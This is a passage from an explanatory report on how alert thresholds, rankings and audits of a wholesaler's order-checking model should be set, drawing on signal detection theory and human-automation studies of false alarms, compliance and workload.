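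In their model, people respond to a larger share of warnings when the threshold is higher. In one version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the response rate equals the threshold, and protection costs very little compared with the loss. The best threshold is then about 58%, instead of close to zero. The UK Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. In another version, protection costs 1% of the loss and false alarms only slightly discourage people from responding. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half.

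Raising the threshold does not always help this much. Roulston and Smith find a saving of less than 5% when events are rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings, because such warnings hardly ever occur. And if the response rate is the same at every threshold, the costs still determine the best threshold. For example, if planners miss half of the alerts because nobody covers the late shift, a stricter threshold would lose hits without making planners respond more often.

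A company would need to know how its own planners react to false alarms, but Roulston and Smith describe such reactions as poorly understood. The reactions may also change with the latest run of false alarms, which would change the best threshold. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to the user. For the wholesaler, this would mean showing the planner each order's estimated chance of a problem and the cost of letting it through.

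### Two detectors in sequence

The planner is also a detector, with a sensitivity and a threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled people in factories, cockpits and control rooms who examine the data after an automatic monitor alerts them. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best result for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the monitor and the person together, and that adjusting it to the person's workload can bring large gains.

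A simple version multiplies the two hit rates. If the wholesaler's model flags 90% of the problems and planners answer half of the alerts, regardless of which are real, the joint hit rate is 45%, or 18 of the 40 problems. If planners also recognise only 80% of the faulty orders they open, the joint rate falls to 36%. A planner who is short of time could do better by choosing which half of the alerts to open.

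The planner, as the second detector, also removes false alarms. Suppose the planner opens all 134 alerts, recognises 80% of the faulty orders and wrongly changes 10% of the sound ones. The planner then corrects about 29 faulty orders and changes about 10 sound ones, so roughly 75% of the changes are justified, compared with 27% of the alerts. The planner also misses 7 faulty orders that the model had flagged. If the planner looks only at flagged orders, the joint hit rate cannot exceed the model's own.

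A planner who also has some evidence about unflagged orders can do better, and Meyer and Kuchar calculate by how much. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combination has a d′ of about 1.3. The gain is small when one is much better than the other. A person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 reach only 2.06 together. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximate formula for the best joint result:

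joint d′ = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕd′ₐ)

Here h stands for the human and a for the aid. The wholesaler's model has a d′ of 2.9. A planner with a d′ of 1 would add almost nothing to that, while one with a d′ of 2 would raise the total to about 3.3.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the person gives the alert the right weight. Someone who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone, and too little trust in a strong aid can make the joint result worse than the aid's own. Adding a human check to a good model may therefore lead to worse decisions, unless the planner has information that the model lacks, such as what a supplier said on the phone.

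### When it makes sense to ignore an alert

Ignoring an alert is rational when the chance of a problem, given everything the planner knows, is below p*. At the wholesaler, an average alert has a 27% chance of being right and p* is 2%, so ignoring it is an error. Even on the night with only 4 problems, when more than 96% of the alerts are false, a 3.5% chance of saving €980 is worth a €20 check.

When the stakes are lower, ignoring an alert can be the right choice. Nine in ten of the retail alerts need no action. Closing one unread always saves time, but it saves money only if p* is above 10%. If a check costs €20, that happens when the net loss avoided is less than €180. A planner would therefore be right to skip an alert about a few bunches of parsley, but not one about a pallet of infant formula. It is also rational to ignore an alert that comes too late for anyone to act, since checking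 it saves nothing.

The planner's own evidence matters too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best response applies one criterion to items with an alert and another to items without, because the chance of a problem differs between them. With the wholesaler's costs and 40 problems a night, the planner should open a flagged order unless other evidence lowers the odds of a problem by a factor of at least 18. The customer's confirmation that the large quantity is correct might be enough. The planner should open an unflagged order only if other evidence, such as a customer's message about a change of address, raises the odds by a factor of at least 9.5.

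A single outcome cannot show whether a planner was right to dismiss an alert. If the chance of a problem was 1%, dismissing the alert was correct even if the order did have a problem. Patterns over many alerts are more useful. A planner who weighs costs and probabilities will dismiss fewer alerts as the score or the value of the order rises. If a planner dismisses alerts for cheap and expensive orders at the same rate, despite similar scores and checking costs, this suggests that the planner is reacting to the number of alerts and not to what each one is about.

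### Compliance and reliance

So far, we have assumed that a planner who distrusts the model simply answers fewer alerts. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) treats compliance and reliance as separate responses to a warning system. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning about carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail.

False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing, while misses should reduce reliance, because people learn that silence is not safe. When the wholesaler's model is prone to false alarms, flagging 10% of sound orders, the theory predicts that the planner will open its 234 alerts late or not at all. The planner will leave the other 1,766 orders alone, which is reasonable because only 2 of them are faulty. When the model flags only 0.1% of sound orders, it is prone to misses. The theory then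 predicts that the planner will act quickly on its 19 alerts, of which 17 are hits, but will start searching the unflagged orders by hand after learning that 23 problems a night get through.

The alert threshold should also affect the planner's other work. Wickens and Colcombe explain that a low threshold lets people stop watching the raw data, which leaves more attention for other tasks, but it also interrupts them more often. In theory, either effect could be larger. A high threshold interrupts people less often, but they may spend the time saved checking for misses. Researchers have tested these predictions in laboratory experiments.

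Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measure the two responses by comparing a person's cut-off without an aid to the same person's cut-offs with one. Compliance is how far the cut-off falls after an alert, and reliance is how far it rises when there is none. Applying this measure to an example in Meyer and Kuchar shows that some loss of compliance is sensible. In the example, the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, and the aid gives alerts freely. An ideal user would lower the cut-off by 0.63 standard deviations after an alert but raise it by 1.01 without one. Even someone who is never annoyed by false alarms should therefore give this aid's silence more weight than its alerts.

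Definitions of compliance vary, which affects what a company can learn from its logs. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define it as agreeing with an alarm and taking the action it specifies. By this definition, a planner who opens a flagged order, finds it correct and leaves it unchanged has not complied, even though the same planner would have complied if the term meant checking the order. A company that counts only changed orders would record a careful planner with 98 false alarms as ignoring most of the list.

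### What the models assume

The cost formula uses the same values of c and L for every order. In practice, the hundredth check of the morning may cost more than the first because it delays a call to a supplier. A missing pallet of water also matters more in a heatwave. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. If orders with a score of 2% are really faulty 6% of the time, a threshold set at 2% will leave out orders worth checking.

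Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the person and the organisation have the same costs and benefits. A planner whose manager counts late orders but not unnecessary purchases has a reason to approve a doubtful order quickly. This may be rational for the planner even if it costs the company money.

Another assumption is that the errors of the person and the aid are unrelated. Suppose a planner reviewed all 2,000 orders separately and caught 80% of the problems. If the errors were unrelated, the planner would find about 3 of the 4 problems that the model missed. But if both use a stock record that shows 50 crates where there are none, the planner may find none of the 4. Sorkin and Woods allow for this by treating the evidence of the person and the aid as partly correlated. A company would have to estimate that correlation from its own records.

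The basic model also treats events as independent over time, but planning problems often come in groups. When one late ship delays 30 orders, a planner who finds the cause of one alert may resolve the rest with a single call. The model also assumes that an alert does not change how well a person can tell sound items from faulty ones. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that this ability may differ with and without an alert, perhaps because people examine the evidence more carefully after one.

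Finally, the standard theory is based on sorting every item into one of two categories, signal or noise, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. An order one case too large would count as faulty, just like an order a thousand cases too large, unless a company drew a line between them. If the wholesaler counted only errors above €500, the night's orders might contain 15 problems instead of 40, and the model's precision would change even though its scores stayed the same.

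## Theory and simulation: choosing which items a planner should see

The wholesaler's model flagged 134 of the night's 2,000 orders. At five minutes each, the planner would need over eleven hours to check them all. The planner has two hours, which is enough to check 24 and leaves 110 unchecked.

The simplest method is for the planner to check alerts from the highest score down until time runs out. On a quiet day, the planner ends up checking alerts that are probably false, and on a busy day, leaves some that are probably real unchecked. Sorting by score also ignores differences in how serious the problems are and how long each alert takes to check.

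### Three ways to rank two alerts

Suppose alert A flags a salad order that is probably too large, and alert B flags a container of infant formula that may miss its ship. A quick call about the salad could still prevent half the loss. Finding another ship for the formula takes half an hour and would prevent less than a third of its loss.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a problem | 0.8 | 0.2 |
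| Loss if there is a problem | €500 | €10,000 |
| Share of the loss that a check can avoid | 50% | 30% |
| Time needed | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Expected avoidable loss | €200 | €600 |
| Expected avoidable loss per minute | €40 | €20 |

The expected avoidable loss is the probability multiplied by the loss and by the share of it that a check can avoid. A ranks first by probability and by avoidable loss per minute, while B ranks first by avoidable loss.

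The right choice depends on what else the planner could do with the time. If these are the only two alerts and the planner has 30 minutes, B is better, because checking A would save €200 and leave 25 minutes unused. If there are six alerts like A, the planner can check them all in the same 30 minutes and save €1,200, twice as much as B. Ranking by loss per minute therefore works well when there are many short checks to fill the time. When there are a few long checks and not enough time for all of them, the planner has to compare combinations, which is called a knapsack problem.

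The last alert that fits into the planner's day sets the minimum saving per minute for the others. If that alert saves €15 a minute, a 30-minute check has to save at least €450 to be included. B qualifies because it saves €600. Deadlines can change the order again. If the ship with free space closes its bookings at ten and the salad supplier accepts changes until noon, the planner should call about the formula first.

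All of this relies on estimates, and B's are harder to make because the company may have hundreds of past salad orders but only a few missed ships. If B's true probability is below about 7%, its avoidable loss is smaller than A's. Ranking also tends to pick out overestimates, because among many orders with the same true value, those with estimates that happen to be too high rank highest. The planner will therefore usually save less than estimated.

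### When an alert is worth the interruption

A ranked list is designed for a planner who sits down to read it. But many alerts arrive while the planner is doing something else, and they disrupt that work. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, studied this problem with software that monitors a plan while people and robots carry it out. They built one version for army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and another for small teams of robots. They sorted possible alerts into eight categories. These categories also fit stock planning, as these invented examples show.

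| Category | Example from stock planning |
|---|---|
| Plan constraint violated | A delivery will arrive after the plan needs it |
| Policy constraint violated | An order would exceed the limit for one supplier |
| New opportunity detected | A second supplier has spare stock at a lower price |
| Adversarial activity detected | A burst of customer orders looks like fraud |
| Violation, opportunity or adversarial activity projected | A supplier is falling behind and will probably miss Friday's date |
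| Contingency plan suggested | A port strike meets the condition for using another route |
| System problem detected | No sales data has arrived since midnight |
| Reporting requirement triggered | A new supplier's first delivery has arrived, and the planner had asked to know |

A model that scores each order for faults covers only part of this list. A broken data feed, for example, may affect thousands of orders without raising any single order's score.

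Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. The value of information is how much it helps someone make a decision, which is zero if the person already knows it. The value of an alert also depends on the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting that person. News of a cheaper supplier may be useful but not worth breaking off a call about a stopped production line. Conversely, a reminder contains nothing new but is valuable as an alert if the planner has to decide in ten minutes and seems to have forgotten.

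They used rules based on expert advice to place each alert in one of a few priority levels, rather than calculating these values exactly, because the software cannot know all the options or what each is worth to the user. The army version kept a history of the alerts it had given the user. After an alert about a friendly unit, it suppressed similar alerts about that unit for 120 seconds, and it repeated a warning about an enemy only if the threat had grown or come closer. It assumed that users might forget an alert after 12 minutes. It also merged alerts about several small units into one about the larger unit they belonged to. A planning office could use the same methods with longer intervals, such as repeating an alert about a late order only if the delay grows by another two days.

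The team tested the army version in a detailed military simulation that sent it more than 45,000 events in 90 minutes. At battalion level, it produced 73 alerts in that time. SRI International, where the researchers worked, and its military experts judged that the software had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. These experts had also advised on the rules, so they were not independent. The test did not measure whether a commander would make better decisions. The 73 alerts amount to about eight every ten minutes, well above the usual limits for control rooms, so there could still be too many for one person even if nearly all were useful.

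### Estimating the model's errors and the person's

An alert is worth a planner's time only if the planner can do better than the software. A forecast of how many tubs of a new ice cream a store will sell may be very uncertain, but checking it won't help if the planner has no better estimate. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) therefore estimated both the model's error and the person's error for each case.

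They worked with photographs of the retina, from which doctors and a model decided whether a patient with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist. The score for each photograph was:

triage score = estimated human error − estimated model error

The model diagnosed the photographs with the highest scores, and doctors diagnosed the rest. To estimate the errors, the researchers trained a separate network to predict when the diagnostic model would be wrong and another to predict when doctors would disagree. They treated as correct the diagnosis that several doctors agreed on after discussion.

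Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the model about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%, for two reasons. Doctors were less likely than the model to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs, so it made sense to give those to doctors. The division also allowed more doctors to look at each difficult case. For example, with 1,000 photographs and enough staff for 1,000 opinions, if the model decides half of the photographs alone, each of the others can have two opinions.

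A simpler score used only the model's uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is the model's probability that the patient needs a specialist. This also beat doctors alone and the model alone, but by less. In planning, its weakness is that it ignores avoidable loss. Alert A has a probability of 0.8 and alert B a probability of 0.2, so both score 0.16, even though B has three times the avoidable loss.

Raghu and colleagues simulated this arrangement by drawing at random from diagnoses that doctors had already made. The result therefore assumes that doctors who see only difficult photographs would be as accurate as before, but they might take more care or tire sooner.

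The diagnostic model had also learned from all the photographs, including the kind that doctors would later handle. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) instead chose which cases people would handle while fitting the model, so that the model could specialise in the rest. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large example quickly. They used a greedy algorithm, which adds one case at a time, and proved that under certain conditions its result cannot be too far from the best. On data from medical diagnosis and content moderation, the algorithm did better than an adaptation of the earlier method.

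The method needs an estimate of human error for every training case. A planning office can make such estimates only where it has recorded what the planner decided and what happened afterwards. Most orders that went through unread have no such record.

### When more alerts make each check worse

Planners may also become less accurate as the list grows. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, included this effect in their rule for choosing cases. For each item, they calculate a referral index:

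referral index = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if a person decides

The second cost depends on how many items the person receives. For each possible number of items, the software picks the items with the highest indices and adds up those indices. It then chooses the number of items with the highest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this method gives the lowest expected cost if the items are independent and the error rates are known.

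In the experiment, people watched a simulated radar screen and decided whether objects were hostile. The penalty was 8 points for calling a harmless object hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one. If the software estimates a 50% chance that an object is hostile, its better option is to call the object hostile, with an expected penalty of 4 points. A person who follows the full procedure catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of harmless ones, which gives an expected penalty of about 1 point. The index is therefore about 3. For an object with a 5% chance of being hostile, the index is only about 0.2, so referring it to a person gains very little.

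Now suppose the person receives 15 objects but has time for only ten, and the computer decides the other five at random. The index of the first object falls to about 1.7, and the index of the second falls to about −1, so referring the second object does more harm than good. In a planning office, adding a weak alert to a full list can likewise reduce what the planner saves on the stronger alerts.

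In the first experiment, 28 people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two-minute rounds. The researchers kept only the data from the 18 who completed at least 55% of their tasks. A simple model gave error rates close to those observed by assuming that people took 12 seconds per object and that the computer randomly classified the rest, as it did in the experiment. Much of the drop in accuracy may have come from running out of time rather than from worse judgement. The ten people excluded were probably those who struggled most with the load.

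The second experiment had 15 new participants, of whom the researchers kept 14. Each worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under two rules. One rule referred seven objects per batch at random, while the other used the index and rarely referred more than nine. The software decided the rest. Costs were significantly lower with the index (t(13) = 25.61, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). Dividing t by the square root of 14 gives a standardised effect of about 6.8, meaning that the average saving was 6.8 times the standard deviation of savings between participants.

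That very large figure mainly shows that the participants' savings were similar, not how large the savings were. Everyone worked on the same batches, and the software made most of the decisions in each batch, with the same result for everyone. In the researchers' simulations, which also modelled the human, the index cut costs by at least 15% compared with random referral in all 25 sets of conditions. A version that always referred the same number of items did almost as well, which is useful for a company that wants a steady workload. The experiment compared the index only with random referral, so it does not show that the index beats a simpler ranking by probability or uncertainty.

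### A power-grid competition with an attention budget

An attention budget can also span days, so that an alert sent now leaves less room for one later. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition based on this idea. Its 100 participants designed programs to run a simulated power grid for a week at a time in five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a power line. A program that predicted it would lose control of the grid could send the operator an alarm naming one of three regions as the source of the trouble.

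Each alarm used 1 point of the attention budget, which regained 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. A program could therefore send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

An alarm counted only if the program sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because an operator needs time to study the problem but learns too little from a very early alarm about when the failure will come. A week without a failure earned 100 points. A failure with a valid alarm earned up to 100, depending on the timing and the region, and a failure without one lost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

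The two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. With so few failures, a difference of one is weak evidence that the winner was better at giving warnings.

How they spent their budgets is more informative. When a line was overloaded, the winner searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would solve the problem, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more quickly to overloads, and had less than 1 point left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. In the winner's three failures without a valid warning, the alarm came only ten minutes before the end.

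Most alarms did not precede a failure. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over roughly 130 simulated days, but warned of only 5 failures in time. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the program may have only narrowly avoided a failure. But the only scoring penalty for an unnecessary alarm was that it used up part of the budget. Judging by the published scores, only one of the nine valid alarms from the two programs named the right region.

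Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule on two other programs over 24 simulated months. The rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 months for a program that did nothing to control the grid, but in only 10 for one that tried to fix problems. The second program solved some of the overloads itself, so the alarms about them wasted budget. When the researchers added simulations of further line failures, the figures rose to 21 and 13. Similarly, an alert about a shortage wastes a planner's time if the next planning run would have fixed the shortage anyway.

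No human operator took part in the competition. The budget stood in for one, and nobody intervened after an alarm. The competition therefore tested whether programs could send warnings in time, not whether a person would have prevented the blackout. The budget also treated every alarm as equally demanding, although a real operator might need two minutes for one and an hour for another.

The French grid operator RTE launched this series of competitions in 2019. The theme of the 2022 and 2023 editions was future energy sources and carbon neutrality, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). AI4REALNET, a European research project, has since worked on AI assistants for the people who run power grids and railways. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) list an alarm function as part of its assistant. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid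 assistant goes open source* reports that the plans for moving the assistant from simulation to real operation include alerting the operator when limited data prevents full autonomy. On the related open-source platform AINETUS, "smart alarm management" is still a planned use, according to LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software.

The project also pays more attention to real users. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, including procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. One of the project's publications, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), concerns GridOptions, a tool for dealing with overloaded lines. To find out whether an attention budget prevents failures, researchers would have to give real operators the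 alarms, let them act and compare different budgets.

### What a ranking hides

A planner who checks the top 24 alerts does not see the other 110. If the screen shows an empty list at the end of the morning, the manager may think that everything is under control. Showing the expected avoidable loss from the unchecked alerts would be more useful. If another hour of checking would save €900 and an hour of a colleague's time costs €50, the company needs more people checking alerts.

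A ranking by loss may never show the planner some kinds of items. Orders for small village shops, for example, rarely involve large sums, so they may rank too low every day, even if the same shop runs out of bread every week. A company could reserve a few places on the list for items that no one has checked for a long time.

A ranking can also hide a group of small problems with one cause, such as 30 orders delayed by the same late ship. Suppose each order has an expected avoidable loss of €40 and takes five minutes to check. At €8 a minute, all 30 rank below both A and B. Their combined expected loss is €1,200. If one 20-minute call to the shipping company can resolve them all, the call saves €60 a minute and belongs at the top of the list.

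Computer-security teams use a similar idea. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems that add up the risk from many small signals about the same user or computer and alert an analyst only when the total crosses a threshold. Product documentation reports far fewer alerts with this method, but the survey found little peer-reviewed evidence on the commercial versions. *Topic 3 GPST Stage 2*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes methods for detecting sudden spikes in grid alarms and grouping the alarms within them. Tests on real data from the Australian market operator AEMO gave promising results.

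Grouping items into one alert can hide differences between them. Thirty late orders may come from the same port but have two different causes, and a planner who closes the group after fixing one cause will miss the other. The alert should therefore list the orders it covers and let the planner separate them.

The hardest errors to find are those the model fails to detect. If a product record says that a case holds 12 jars when it holds 24, the model may give the order a very low probability of a problem. Multiplying that probability by the possible loss still gives a small number, so the order stays near the bottom of the list. Raghu and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated their analysis on a second set of photographs. They trained their system three times, and one version placed two wrong diagnoses among the 10% of cases it ranked as safest to automate. The correct answers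 in this set were less certain, but the result shows that a model for predicting errors can itself be confidently wrong.

Monitoring a model's scores can help when conditions change, and the security survey describes methods that trigger retraining when predictions shift unusually. But these methods cannot detect a change in outcomes if the scores look the same as before, so someone has to check some of the items the model classifies as safe.

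### Random audits of unflagged items

In a random audit, the planner or a colleague checks a few unflagged orders, picked at random by the software, to learn how many problems the model misses. A ranking by avoidable loss would not choose these orders, because checking them saves little. If 1 in 500 unflagged orders has a problem that costs €1,000, a check saves at most €2 on average.

Rare problems require large samples. If 1 in 500 orders has a problem, an audit of 1,000 orders will find two on average, but it has a 14% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of orders checked). With 1,900 unflagged orders a night, there could still be nearly six missed problems every night.

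The audit also takes time from other work. Checking four orders a night at five minutes each takes 20 minutes, a sixth of the planner's two hours, and at that rate 1,000 orders take 250 nights. If the alerts the planner would otherwise check save €15 a minute, each night's audit costs about €300 in lost savings. A company may prefer to give the audits to someone else or do more of them on quiet days. It can also learn from its records, which later show late deliveries and empty shelves even if nobody checked the order, so audits are most useful for problems the records don't show.

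A company can get more from the same number of checks by sampling expensive orders more often, as long as every order has some chance of selection. Suppose it audits 1 in 50 expensive orders and 1 in 500 cheap ones. Each problem it finds then represents 50 problems among expensive orders or 500 among cheap ones. If it finds two problems in expensive orders and one in a cheap order, it estimates 600 missed problems. That estimate is very uncertain because 500 of the 600 come from a single order. Checking only orders just below the threshold would find more problems per hour, but it would miss the wrong case size because the model gave that order a low score.

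The person doing the audit needs evidence that the model did not use, such as a count of the jars in an opened case. A planner who knows which items are audits may expect to find nothing and look less carefully. Adding four unlabeled audits to a list of 24 alerts avoids this, but if half of the alerts are real, it lowers the share of real problems on the list from 50% to about 43%, and the planner may start to trust the list less.

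Audits also provide training data. A model that learns only from orders that planners checked gets little information about the rest, and may keep giving low scores to the same kinds of faulty orders. Results from randomly chosen orders can correct this if the company records how likely each order was to be chosen.

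## Laboratory experiments on catching and missing alerts

The earlier calculations assumed how often the wholesaler's planners answer alerts. Laboratory experiments measure this rate and how often people find problems that no alert pointed out. A participant typically searches images or watches instruments while an automatic aid marks some items as suspect. The tasks come from driving, flying, mine-hunting and factory inspection, not from planning. In most of the experiments, the researchers set the aid's errors in advance instead of using a trained model.

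### How accurate an aid needs to be

Researchers often describe an aid by its reliability, the share of cases it gets right. People depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but perhaps not by enough. Wickens and Colcombe, drawing partly on a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, conclude that below about 75% reliability, people may keep following an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe equate 75% reliability with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, the value for an aid that catches 75% of problems and wrongly flags 25% of sound items.

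The 75% figure makes sense only where problems are common. If 40 of 2,000 orders were faulty, a model that never raised an alert would classify 98% of the orders correctly but be useless. An aid with a d′ of 1.35 could flag 30 of the faulty orders and 490 sound ones, so under 6% of its alerts would be correct. A planning office should therefore compare aids by sensitivity rather than by the percentage of correct answers.

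Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. The students judged from the length of bars in a picture whether each product was faulty, and half of the products were. Each student worked first alone and then with one of two aids, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Half of the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table gives the d′ for each arrangement. The last row is calculated from Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best possible combination of person and aid.

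| | Better aid (90%) | Poorer aid (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Students with aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Students with aid and feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Best possible combination | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The students did worse with the poorer aid than they had alone, which fits the 75% line. This is a measured case of automation bias, because they gave weight to advice that was less accurate than their own judgement. The better aid was well above the line, but without feedback it brought no significant improvement, even though the students would have done better by simply copying it.

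Even a fairly accurate aid can fail to help when people have become good at the task. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people from a Canadian university community searched for mines in sonar images, half of which contained them. The aid was correct on 83% of the images. Without it, participants were right 70% of the time at first and 84% by their second unaided block. With it, they were right 81% or 82% of the time, depending on the aid's setting.

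These results suggest that how reliable an aid must be to be useful depends on who uses it. A model that helps a new buyer may not help someone who has ordered dairy products for ten years. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that a person and an aid should share a decision only when they use different information or methods, and that otherwise the more sensitive of the two should decide alone.

### False alarms compared with misses

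Two aids with the same reliability can make different kinds of error, depending on their thresholds. In a simulated drone task by Dixon and Wickens, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when the aid raised many false alarms, according to Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

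Many researchers consider false alarms more harmful than misses, because false alarms are easier to notice. A planner who opens a flagged order and finds nothing wrong knows that the alert was false, but may never hear about a faulty order that the model missed.

Knocton and colleagues compared false alarms and misses directly by testing an aid at two settings, each with 17 errors per 100 images. One setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Participants' sensitivity was significantly lower than in their second unaided block when the aid made more false alarms, but not when it made more misses. However, the researchers report no significant difference between the two settings, so this is only weak evidence that false alarms do more harm.

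The "cry wolf" effect predicts that people will dismiss more alerts as false alarms increase. Participants who had not been told the false-alarm rate instead reported more mines when the aid marked more images. Their trust in the aid did not differ between the settings. One possible reason is that they received no feedback during these blocks, so they could not be sure which alarms were false.

Which items the aid gets wrong also matters. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Madhavan and others in which people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it made none on difficult ones. Similarly, a planner who sees an alert on a milk order that has gone out every Friday for a year may take the next alert less seriously. In a luggage-screening task, by contrast, people found threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing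 like a threat. Obvious false alarms may reduce trust but take little time to dismiss.

### Testing the "cry wolf" effect

A single false alarm can have a large effect if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers aged 19 to 85 in a motorway simulator for about half an hour. Each driver received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One alert was false, meaning that no vehicle appeared. It came first for half the drivers and second for the rest.

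The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed it by an average of 1.58 seconds. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed it by an average of 8.45 seconds when they got their first true alert. By the third alert, which was true for everyone, all drivers had experienced one true alert and one false one. The average delays were then 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, and the order of the earlier alerts no longer mattered.

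One true alert therefore seems to have repaired much of the damage. The comparison at the first true alert is imperfect because it was the first alert of any kind for one group and the second for the other, so some of the fast responses may have come from novelty. The result gives companies introducing alerts a reason to start with a strict threshold, so that planners' first few alerts are likely to be right.

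Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, exposed drivers to many more false alarms, though not in their first experiment. In that experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds, all with a hazard, and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or right. In one block, three beeps sounded in four-fifths of the clips, between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. The other clips in the block had no beeps, so the warning system missed some hazards but gave no false alarms. The beeps sped up responses at every timing, by up to about 400 milliseconds, but the earliest beeps lowered accuracy by about 3%.

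The second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched clips, half of which showed no hazard. The beep was correctly present or absent in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other. Song and Wolfe expected the more reliable beeps to help more, but neither group responded to hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 19 to 1 for accuracy and 12 to 1 for speed.

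This complicates the usual account that people respond more to more reliable alerts. At 50% reliability, the beeps sounded equally often with and without a hazard, so ignoring them was correct. At 80%, four in five beeps were right, far above the wholesaler's 27% precision, yet drivers still gained nothing from them. Drivers did still hear the beeps, since they answered faster after a clip without a hazard if a beep had sounded during it.

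However, the drivers had little room to improve their accuracy, because they were already right about 93% of the time. If that figure applied equally to clips with and without hazards, Meyer and Kuchar's formula implies that ideal use of the 80% beeps would have raised it to only about 94%. Song and Wolfe also mention that near-perfect performance may have hidden a benefit. High accuracy does not explain why the beeps didn't speed up responses, since a beep at the same moment had sped them up in the first experiment.

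Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, regardless of the rate. Their participants had at least 20, while several earlier simulator studies had 8 or fewer. Song and Wolfe did not test this by varying the number. Their two experiments also differed in the task, not only in false alarms. Every clip in the first experiment had a hazard, so a beep could only mean "respond now", while in the second, participants first had to decide whether there was a hazard.

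Earlier driving studies also gave mixed results. Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false alarms. Other studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. Drivers seem to distinguish false alarms from unnecessary alarms, which have an understandable cause, such as a pedestrian who approaches the kerb and then stops. Unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false ones. An alert about a huge beer order would be unnecessary in this sense if the planner could see that the order was for a festival. If the planner could see no reason for the alert, it might look like a software fault.

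People also differ in how they respond to alerts. Weibull and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants worked on a demanding task while an alarm of varying reliability sounded. Participants generally answered more often when the alarm was more reliable, but some answered every alarm and one answered none. The theoretical example in which planners answer a share of alerts equal to the precision may therefore be roughly right for a team overall but wrong for many of its members.

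False alarms appear to make people respond less mainly when they learn that the alarms were false and can do the task without them. Weibull's drivers saw that no ambulance came, and Song and Wolfe's drivers received feedback after every clip. Knocton's participants received no feedback and did not become more dismissive. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

### Rare problems

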